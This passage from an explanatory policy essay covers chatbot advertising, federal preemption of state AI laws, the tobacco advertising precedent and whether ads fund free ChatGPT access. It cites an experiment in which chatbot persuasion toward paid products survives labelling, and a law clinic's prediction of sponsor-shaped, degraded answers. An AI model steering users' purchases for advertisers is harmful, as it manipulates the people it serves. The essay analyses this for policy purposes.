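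The AI industry's political money has mostly gone into a broader fight over whether US states may regulate AI at all. In August 2025 the political group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours one national framework over separate state laws. The House of Representatives had voted that May to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a draft federal law to override many of them, with an exception for child safety.

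An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. If Congress overrode state laws but exempted those that protect minors, state bans on advertising to minors would be safer than a law like Utah's, which also protects adults.

Tobacco shows how such an override can outlast the bargain that produced it. In 1969 the cigarette companies told Congress they were willing to leave television and radio. J. Skelly Wright, who dissented in the 1971 case, explained that the anti-smoking messages accompanying their commercials were driving away customers, but no company could stop advertising alone without losing ground to its rivals. By leaving together, they would save about $250 million on advertising and get rid of most of the anti-smoking messages. In return for leaving, they got a delay in FTC action and a ban on stricter state rules.

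In 1999, the Massachusetts attorney general wrote regulations to "close holes" in the settlement with the tobacco companies. The United States Supreme Court threw out the limits on cigarette advertising because the federal ban on stricter rules overrode them, so it did not decide whether those limits violated free speech. The state argued that it was regulating only where advertisements could go, but the court found that the federal law made no exception for such rules. In 2009, Congress gave states back some power over the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising.

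Congress could make the same trade for chatbots by passing a mild requirement to label paid mentions and, in the same law, barring states from banning such mentions. Operators would have good reason to welcome that law, since labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence in the book experiment. Anyone who wants a stronger rule therefore has reason to check first whether a federal bill would override state law.

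### Does advertising pay for free access?

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and most of them pay nothing. The service is expensive to run, and OpenAI argues that advertising pays for a faster and better free version. If a law took that revenue away, the company could cut the free plan, which would most hurt people who can't spare $20 a month. For someone without access to a tutor or a lawyer, losing free access would be much worse than seeing ads.

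Quebec's ban gives some support to this argument, since private stations in Montreal cut back on children's programmes after it. Public television filled part of that gap, but no public chatbot of ChatGPT's size exists to do the same.

Lost revenue is a strong argument against a total ban but a weak one against a ban on paid mentions. OpenAI says it sells no paid mentions, so banning them would not reduce its current revenue. Even a total ban would have cost fairly little at the August rate. Replacing $1 billion a year would take about 4.2 million extra subscribers at $240 a year, or roughly one in 290 weekly users, before counting the cost of serving them. Replacing $2.4 billion would take 10 million. If advertising revenue grows to tens of billions of dollars a year, subscriptions couldn't easily replace it.

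CIPPIC, the Canadian law clinic, doubts that OpenAI is really protecting free access. It notes that nothing binds the company to its principles, that people on the free plan get fewer messages if they turn advertisements off, and that people on the cheap Go plan can't turn them off. It also expects a company that depends on advertising revenue to keep its answers only good enough to stop users from leaving. That prediction may be too pessimistic, since users can switch chatbots more easily than they can leave a social network where all their friends are. But if it is even partly right, free access to advice shaped by sponsors is worth less than free access to ChatGPT as it is now.

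The operators' best reply is that a ban on paid mentions would give up future revenue, some of which could support a better free plan. Advertisers would surely pay more for a chatbot that persuades people to buy their products than for a box under the answer. But they would pay more only because the chatbot had changed what its users bought, so users would bear part of the cost through worse or more expensive purchases.

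A ban would also protect chatbot companies from competitive pressure to sell recommendations. If one company starts selling them and spends the proceeds on a better free service, its rivals will be under pressure to follow, much as no cigarette company could easily stop advertising on television while its rivals continued. A company that intends to keep its answers independent would lose little from a law that requires its competitors to do the same.
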